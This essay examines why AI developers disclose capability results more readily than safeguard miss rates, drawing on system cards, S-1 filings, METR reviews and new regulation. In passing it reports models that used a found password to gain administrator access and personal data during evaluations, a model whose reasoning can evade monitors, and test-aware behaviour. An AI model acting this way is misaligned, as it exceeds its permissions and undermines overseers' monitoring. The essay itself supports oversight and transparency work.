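Developers have reserved the right to withhold commercial information. Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, promising to be open about how they carry out safety evaluations. Nolan and Kahn (2025) point out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the promise has an exception for disclosures that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The companies agreed to share the more detailed information with their home governments instead. Some transparency laws also allow developers to redact trade secrets.

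Safeguards contain valuable engineering. To make Fable 5's biology classifier more precise, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting its "constitution", the rules that separate allowed content from blocked content. It also consulted internal and external experts, created new training data and retrained the classifier. A rival with the rules and the data could skip much of that work and frustrate fewer customers. Anthropic published neither, but security would be as good a reason as competition to keep them private.

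System cards often describe how safeguards are designed but leave out their results, which is the opposite of what we would expect if developers were protecting trade secrets. Anthropic explains how its two-stage cyber classifier works, and Google has published research on how it builds probes. The cards often omit counts and error rates, from which a competitor could learn how good a safeguard is but not how to build one.

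Capability tests also involve valuable methods, such as the prompts and tools that bring out a model's full ability. None of the three cards Reed and colleagues examined described those methods fully. If developers protect their methods for testing both capabilities and safeguards, trade secrecy can make the whole card vaguer, but it doesn't explain why they report capability scores more readily than safeguard scores.

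### Legal and investor exposure

Investors or victims of misuse could use a published miss rate against the developer. If a developer wrote that its classifier blocked 95% of harmful requests and the true figure turned out to be 80%, investors might argue that it had misled them. If it accurately reported that one harmful request in five got through, and someone later used the model to cause harm, the victims' lawyers could argue that it had released the model knowing the danger. A developer that said only that its safeguards were imperfect would give both groups less evidence.

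Anthropic's S-1 contains a warning of this kind. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company as writing that its safeguards are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Investors learn from the warning that safeguards have failed, but not how often. The phrase "have been" is probably deliberate, because a warning that something might happen can mislead investors if it already has.

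Safety problems can hurt a developer financially. After one jailbreak, export controls took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for a time. Nolan reports that the S-1 also warns that a catastrophic incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Ratings from safety reports also reach investors. The trading platform Webull carried a summary of the August risk report, including Anthropic's statement that it was less confident than before in its "low" rating for the risk from automated AI research.

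None of this shows that lawyers removed a number from a system card. US securities law gives companies a reason to disclose as well as to stay silent, since they can be liable for leaving an important risk out of a filing. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed in the S-1 that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information.

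Anthropic had been similarly specific before the filing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes that disclosure and others from the August risk report. The admission about the filters was embarrassing and included a specific number, and outsiders would have had difficulty discovering it. A company whose main concern was to avoid helping plaintiffs would probably have left it out.

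The length of Anthropic's filing is weak evidence of candour. Mills puts its risk section at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, and calls it unusually candid. But Quantinuum, another technology company, wrote about 50,400 words, and Jay Ritter, a finance professor cited in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, notes that companies going public commonly list many risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

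Going public may still change what Anthropic is willing to write. For years, its warnings about AI helped to set it apart from competitors, according to a commentary by The State of AI, whereas the risk factors in a prospectus carry legal liability. One mildly reassuring early sign is that in November, after the filing, Anthropic still reported that suspicions of being tested influenced Mythos 5.2's choices more often than Mythos 5.1's.

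### Launch schedules

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Nolan and Kahn reported that the company was promoting the model by claiming that it "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins". A spokesperson told them on 2 April that a report with safety information was "forthcoming", but Google still hadn't published one a week later. The company had agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on major new models, covering safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. In 2025 OpenAI had also published the card for its Deep Research product weeks after the launch.

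Outside experts blamed competition. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute said the pressure to be first had grown, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology concluded that companies that couldn't keep their own transparency promises were releasing models too quickly. These are inferences, as Google gave no commercial reason in its statement. Google also said it had tested the model before release and, if it did, only the publication of the results was late.

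The delay shows that Google could have its marketing claims ready for a launch without having its safety report ready. It doesn't explain why disclosure differs between capabilities and safeguards, because readers had to wait for both the dangerous-capability results and the description of safeguards.

Anthropic has been more open about how its schedule affects safeguards. In the August post, it says it aims to get Fable 5's abilities to as many users as possible, as quickly as possible. Waiting for much better biology safeguards would have delayed general access by "weeks or months", so Anthropic released the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Launch pressure made the safeguard cruder in this case, but also stricter, because Anthropic chose to inconvenience its customers instead of accepting more danger.

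Mills quotes a warning in Anthropic's S-1 that capabilities may advance faster than the company's ability to "develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Developers learn how well safeguards work by validating them, so a developer that runs short of time for validation will have less to report about their effectiveness. The warning tells investors what might happen and is not an admission that Anthropic has skipped any tests.

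Coxon had joined Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. The State of AI reports his view that the safety work there is sincere but hard to protect while competitors keep advancing. His complaint was about the race towards superintelligence, so it supports the idea that competition puts pressure on safety work in general, but it doesn't show that competition shortened any company's chapter on safeguards.

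Reused text fits the schedule explanation better. To learn about Fable 5.1's biological safeguards, a reader has to go back to the June card for Fable 5, which describes the biology classifier as it was before Anthropic retrained it in August. The August post explains the change, but the reader would have to know that the post exists. Copying a sentence is quick, whereas testing the new classifier on the new model and writing up the results could take weeks.

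The slowness of some tests explains less of the difference, because developers run slow tests on capabilities too. For example, Anthropic's September card includes its crop-disease exercise and its expert ratings.

Pressure to launch could grow after the share sale. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI released a stronger chatbot first, analysts might consider Anthropic too slow and too safe. But outside shareholders would have limited power to force a change. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure that gives a company organised by the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters and lets a separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elect a majority of the board. A falling share price could still influence managers who need to raise money or retain employees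 who are paid partly in stock.

### The August announcement on false positives

Disclosure of false positives, the harmless requests that a classifier flags, is a good test of commercial influence because paying customers notice them. A biologist whose harmless question goes to a weaker model may complain or switch to a competitor. When a classifier misses a harmful request, the person who sent it has no reason to report it. If commercial interest shapes disclosure, a developer is likely to say more about the harmless requests it flags than about the harmful ones it misses.

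Anthropic's August post fits that prediction. The company says the retrained classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. It gives no matching figure for missed harmful requests and says only that it verified the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research.

Readers can infer almost nothing about the undisclosed miss rate from the 85% figure. Suppose the old classifier caused 10,000 fallbacks, ten of them for people seeking help with a weapon, and the new classifier causes 1,500 on the same traffic. The reduction is 85% whether those 1,500 include all ten dangerous requests or none of them. Harmful requests are presumably so rare that even a very high miss rate would barely change the total number of fallbacks.

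The figure shows how broad the original safeguard was. If traffic stayed the same and the new classifier rarely flags anything the old one ignored, about 85% of the earlier fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic now lets Fable 5 answer. The company says most of the benefit should go to people asking everyday health and educational questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the fallback, so professional researchers gain much less.

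A safeguard can let more requests through without getting weaker if its classifier gets better at telling harmless questions from dangerous ones, which is what Anthropic says happened. To support that claim, Anthropic could have run the old and new versions on the same set of harmful requests, some of them disguised, and published the share each one caught. Readers can conclude from the post that Fable 5 became much more convenient, but they can't tell whether the protection got weaker, stayed the same or improved.

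Fallbacks are easier to count than misses, which is a simpler explanation for the imbalance. The system can log each fallback, but to find misses Anthropic needs examples that people have already labelled as harmful. However, the company had evidently tested the classifier on such content, because it describes the result in words. It had also published a catch rate about a month earlier, for the classifier it added to get Fable 5 and Mythos 5 back on the market.

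The July announcement was for readers who wanted to know whether Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak, and the August one was for users annoyed by blocked questions. Each gave the number its audience was most likely to ask for. This suggests, from only two examples, that Anthropic chooses which numbers to publish by what its audience asks about. If so, it would leave out the miss rate whenever nobody with influence was asking about it, even if it wasn't deliberately concealing anything.

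There is little evidence that false positives reduced Anthropic's sales. The company admits in the post that it knew the restrictions would frustrate legitimate users, but it doesn't mention lost revenue. Mowshowitz attributes the company's slower third-quarter growth to other causes, including problems with data retention for Fable, customers' dislike of several Opus models and the strength of Astra.

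OpenAI doesn't fit the prediction. Its card for Astra reports both the rise in refusals of harmless biology requests, which customers won't like, and SecureBio's figure for requests that Astra answered but should have refused. If commercial interest governed both companies the same way, OpenAI would have had as much reason as Anthropic to leave out SecureBio's figure.

### Unflattering results and the cost of publishing them

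Both companies also volunteer bad news about their models' behaviour. The fifth of seven points in OpenAI's safety overview is that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI put this on the page that journalists and customers were most likely to read, and added that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The other points mostly describe improvements. For example, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

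Anthropic changed its misalignment rating from "very low" to the less favourable "low" in its August risk report, then used the new rating in the Fable 5.1 card. The Next Web notes that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". The change was therefore a modest concession, but the company could have avoided it, and made it less than three months before publicly filing to sell shares.

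These disclosures show that developers publish some findings that make them look bad. A reputation for honesty may be worth more to a developer than avoiding embarrassment, especially if it markets itself on safety. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic presents its share offering as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. Admitting a weakness can therefore be both sincere and good for business, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive contributed.

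Candour about risk can also hurt a developer's business. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). This problem may grow as models become more dangerous, because an honest report of high risk could lead a government to stop a release. A developer would then have the strongest incentive to soften its report at the time when readers most needed accurate information.

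Critics can also discourage disclosure if they attack a developer for the flaws it reveals and ignore a rival that reveals nothing. Anthropic's plan to secretly weaken some of Fable 5's answers drew criticism because the company had described it in the system card, and Fortune (2026) covered the reversal two days later. The criticism improved the safeguard, but a company that had done the same thing without disclosing it might have escaped criticism and kept the original safeguard.

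Withholding information is sometimes riskier for a company than disclosing it. Google's missing card drew accusations of broken promises, and Nolan and Kahn treated it as a more serious failure than Meta's report on Llama 4, which critics had called short and lacking in detail. The risk probably depends on whether anyone notices the omission. A missing report is obvious on launch day, but only a close reader would notice that a card leaves out a miss rate.

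Critics can reduce the penalty for candour by asking every developer the same question. Someone who objects to Astra's reduced monitorability could also ask Google and Anthropic how their latest models compare with their previous ones on the same measure. For the August biology update, a critic could ask Anthropic for the old and new classifiers' catch rates on the same set of harmful requests, and ask OpenAI and Google for the same comparison whenever they loosen a safeguard.

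## What regulators and outside reviewers are shown

A developer that won't publish a figure can still show it in confidence to a regulator or an outside reviewer. What it shares privately can help explain why the public card omits the figure. If developers withhold details of their safeguards for security reasons, they should be willing to show those details to people they trust. If good metrics don't exist, the private documents should also contain little detail. If the reasons are commercial, the withheld material should tend to be embarrassing or useful to rivals.

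The same omission can fit more than one of these predictions. For example, a record of a monitor missing a dangerous action would embarrass the company and also help anyone trying to evade the monitor.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. A system card can serve as that report. The Act concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons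 of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer sends a Model Report to the European AI Office, the regulator for these models, and publishes a summary if the public needs one to assess or reduce the risks.

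| Disclosure | On capabilities | On safeguards | Permitted redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: public report on a new model | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Summary of other steps taken under the framework | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, and whatever other laws require |
| California: regular summary for the state | Catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models | Nothing specific | None listed, but the summary is exempt from public-records requests |
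| EU Code: public summary | High-level description of the results of the risk assessment | High-level description of the measures | Details that would weaken the safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
| EU Code: Model Report for the AI Office | All relevant test results, with methods, scoring and comparisons with humans | All measures, how they meet the Code's robustness requirement, and their limitations | Only what national security laws require |

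Neither the Act nor the Code requires a particular performance figure for safeguards. Under the California Act, a developer must explain in its framework how it reviews whether its safeguards are adequate and how it uses outside parties to assess their effectiveness, but it can comply without publishing a refusal rate or a miss rate for any model.

The EU Code comes closer. Signatories must use safeguards robust enough to withstand pressure such as jailbreaking. In the Model Report, they must also compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when testers have brought out its full abilities. That comparison would be hard to make well without testing the whole product. However, the Code lets developers express risk estimates in words and sets no minimum catch rate or test size.

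The Code is also more specific about capability tests than about safeguards. Its requirements for model evaluations resemble the STREAM checklist, and developers must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For safeguards, developers must describe the measures, explain how they meet the robustness requirement and state their limitations. Tests of safeguards may also count as evaluations, and the more detailed rules would then apply to them. But a developer that followed the two lists literally could send the regulator a report that, like many public cards, gives more detail about capability tests than about safeguards.

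The two sets of rules also differ in whether regulators see what the public can't. The AI Office should receive almost everything, as we would expect if details are withheld from the public for security. California's officials don't automatically receive the unredacted version of a card. The developer must keep that version for five years and describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose. If OpenAI redacted its misuse monitor's miss rate for security reasons, the California Act wouldn't require it to send the figure to the state.

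Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California, but a jailbreak that has caused no harm wouldn't normally qualify. A company that found a universal jailbreak in its own tests could therefore fix it without telling the state.

The Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. An exact catch rate is easier to challenge than a general assurance, as it is in investor lawsuits, so the ban discourages developers from publishing false numbers but doesn't encourage them to publish accurate ones.

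EU officials must protect the confidential information they receive, so outsiders can't tell whether the Model Reports contain the figures missing from the public cards. The best evidence about what developers disclose in private comes from independent reviewers who are allowed to publish their conclusions.

### METR's October review

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models and investigates how companies manage their risks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's August argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's or users' wishes. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight.

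Anthropic builds the argument from eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Others concern safeguards, such as the claim that monitoring and other controls would probably stop catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment. The argument therefore depends on limits to the models' abilities as well as on how well the company trains and monitors them.

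METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. Jurkovic and colleagues based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave much less weight to the safeguards or to alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their agreement with Anthropic is only limited reassurance, because limited abilities will stop being a good reason to call the risk low as the models improve.

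The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have overestimated that monitoring, even if everything in the report was accurate.

The finding fits the commercial explanation, because the withheld material was unflattering. It also fits the security explanation, because the examples might have shown how to get past the monitoring, and Anthropic did show them to a trusted reviewer. But the company could have warned readers that the public examples gave too favourable a picture without helping anyone evade the monitoring.

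Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues report that they made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but didn't change their conclusions during its checks. Anthropic also let METR publish a finding that the withheld examples made the monitoring look worse, so it probably wasn't determined to hide the weakness.

### When the private evidence is thin too

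An earlier Anthropic report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. In its May 2026 review, METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found that the report didn't adequately support it. One piece of evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative answer.

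METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because it also had its own evaluation results and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. The review had some practical effect, since METR updated it to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal evaluation suites, monitoring for signs of faster research and the staff survey as non-public evidence behind Anthropic's argument. It notes that Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with METR in other collaborations. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out of the report.

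These reviews support the explanation that developers lack good metrics. Reviewers with private access still found a weak survey in one case and methods that might miss misalignment in the other. But some of the weakness came from Anthropic not using its existing tools carefully enough. Better metrics wouldn't have prevented the counting error, and Anthropic could already have run a larger survey.

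However, the reviews cover misaligned models and automated research, which are both harder to measure than misuse. A developer can test a biology classifier on labelled harmful requests, but it has no comparable examples for testing whether a model is hiding its aims. So Anthropic may still have figures on how often its biology classifiers miss harmful requests, even though its private evidence about misalignment is thin.

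Outside reviewers sometimes find a developer's redactions acceptable. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of the risk report both with and without redactions. METR concluded that the redactions were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. A reviewer who can compare the two versions can check whether an omission is misleading.

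METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Except where the report notes otherwise, METR's conclusions didn't depend on important information that the companies had redacted. Secrecy was a much bigger problem when METR studied the pace of AI research.

### The redacted assessment of November

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI development. METR had far more access for this assessment than for its October review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff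 numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR saw internal training metrics, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models. Anthropic could turn down individual requests for information, but the access was better than METR had expected. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

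Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

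The 95% interval for this estimate is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace has doubled and the causes add together, then without AI the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times the old rate.

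Readers can question the index figures, but they can't fully check the overall judgement. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

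Developers withhold capability findings too, as the redactions show. A rival can learn very little about how to train a better model from the number of browser exploits a model has built, so a developer loses little by publishing that number. Evidence about why research has sped up could help a competitor much more. The gap between what companies disclose about capabilities and about safeguards therefore depends partly on which capabilities are compared. It is large for virology scores but may disappear for AI research.

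Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that McCandlish defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. Neither reason is about stopping a would-be attacker. Keeping such details from rivals protects a company's commercial advantage, and if the company thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast, it also has a safety reason not to help them work faster.

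### The difference between the private and public wording

Anthropic also described the speed-up from AI differently in the public and private versions of its August risk report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was large but less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

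The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, and the public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out the company's uncertainty. Readers could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic had ruled out a factor of 2, when it had privately written that this was plausible. Publishing that doubt would have told competitors very little about Anthropic's methods, so the stated reason for the November redactions doesn't explain this omission well. A wish to make the report sound more settled or less alarming would explain it better, although ordinary editing for brevity could have had the same result.

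The omitted doubt could have affected how readers judged the company's safety threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based partly on the private version, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

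Anthropic did publish other unflattering facts in the same report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that the company revealed alarming things it had no obligation to disclose, including a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources and another in which Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. These cases would have been obvious candidates for removal if Anthropic had mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment. Usefulness to rivals explains the November redactions better. Anthropic could have withheld the monitoring examples for either reason, or for security.

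METR's reviews can't show how common each motive is. Most of them concern Anthropic, which shared a lot of material, so they contain little about what less open developers withhold. METR also needs the cooperation of the companies it assesses. It lists partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it free access to their models. It also advises the European AI Office. These relationships let METR see evidence that other researchers can't, but they are also a reason to make that evidence public wherever possible.

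### Disclosure without dangerous details

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. She thinks the current enthusiasm for audits is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify. An auditor can check whether a company followed a written procedure, but not whether its risk is "low" when nobody has agreed how to measure it. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence first, much as scientists would.

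She thinks publishing evidence would help several groups. Companies could learn how their rivals align and monitor models, information that is hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists who don't profit from faster AI development could help set standards. The public could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one and publish only the verdict.

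Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property, and METR didn't publish all its methods when it investigated the hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. For the November assessment, which came out six weeks after her essay, METR got unusually good access, but readers still had to rely on its judgement for some of the most important questions. An evaluator that sees more private material can reach a better-informed conclusion but may be able to publish less of its reasoning.

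Her doubts about audits apply less to misuse safeguards, because some claims about those are easy to state precisely. For example, an auditor could run the old and new versions of Fable 5's biology classifier on 2,000 harmful requests kept private, then publish the share each version caught, a comparison missing from Anthropic's August post. If a version caught about 95% and the requests were independent, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. The comparison would show whether the August update had weakened the classifier on those requests, without telling anyone how to get past it.

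A reviewer could also check whether a public summary is fair. OpenAI could give an outside organisation its full Safeguards Report on Astra, and that organisation could list the kinds of information missing from the card and the reason for each omission. It could also state whether the missing material makes the safeguards look stronger or weaker. METR has already done parts of this for Anthropic. The reviewer would need to be free to publish unfavourable findings, because a company with a veto would be most likely to use it when its summary was misleading.

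Documents alone wouldn't be enough to assess some safeguards, because a reviewer who reads about a monitor depends on the examples the developer chose. METR has also red-teamed the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents. Testers who attack a monitor directly can find failures that the company hasn't recorded. Companies that allow this already trust outsiders with sensitive details, so security is a weaker reason to stop those outsiders from publishing how many attacks worked.

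### The White House deadlines

Outside auditors may soon become more common. On 3 December 2026, the Trump administration set dates for commitments in an accord that six companies had signed in September. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each has agreed to do:

- By 31 December 2026: form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls.
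- By 31 January 2027: have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance with the accord.

None of these dates had passed when Stan reported them on 6 December. The commitments are voluntary, the board meeting is only an aim, and the companies haven't set a date for the auditors to finish their work.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that the controls should monitor models' alignment and stop them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor who concentrated on those controls would study the monitoring that METR criticised, but might never test the classifiers meant to stop someone from getting help with a biological weapon.

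The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor could begin work with no agreed standard to apply. The standards are also internal, which suggests each company may write its own. An auditor could then confirm that a company had met its standards without establishing that they were strict enough.

The published commitments require the companies to announce their plans for safety controls, but not what the auditors find. How much the public learns will depend largely on the companies' contracts with auditors. METR's terms gave it the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted its November assessment. An auditor without a similar right might discover that a company's monitoring was weaker than its system card suggested, but be unable to tell anyone outside the company.
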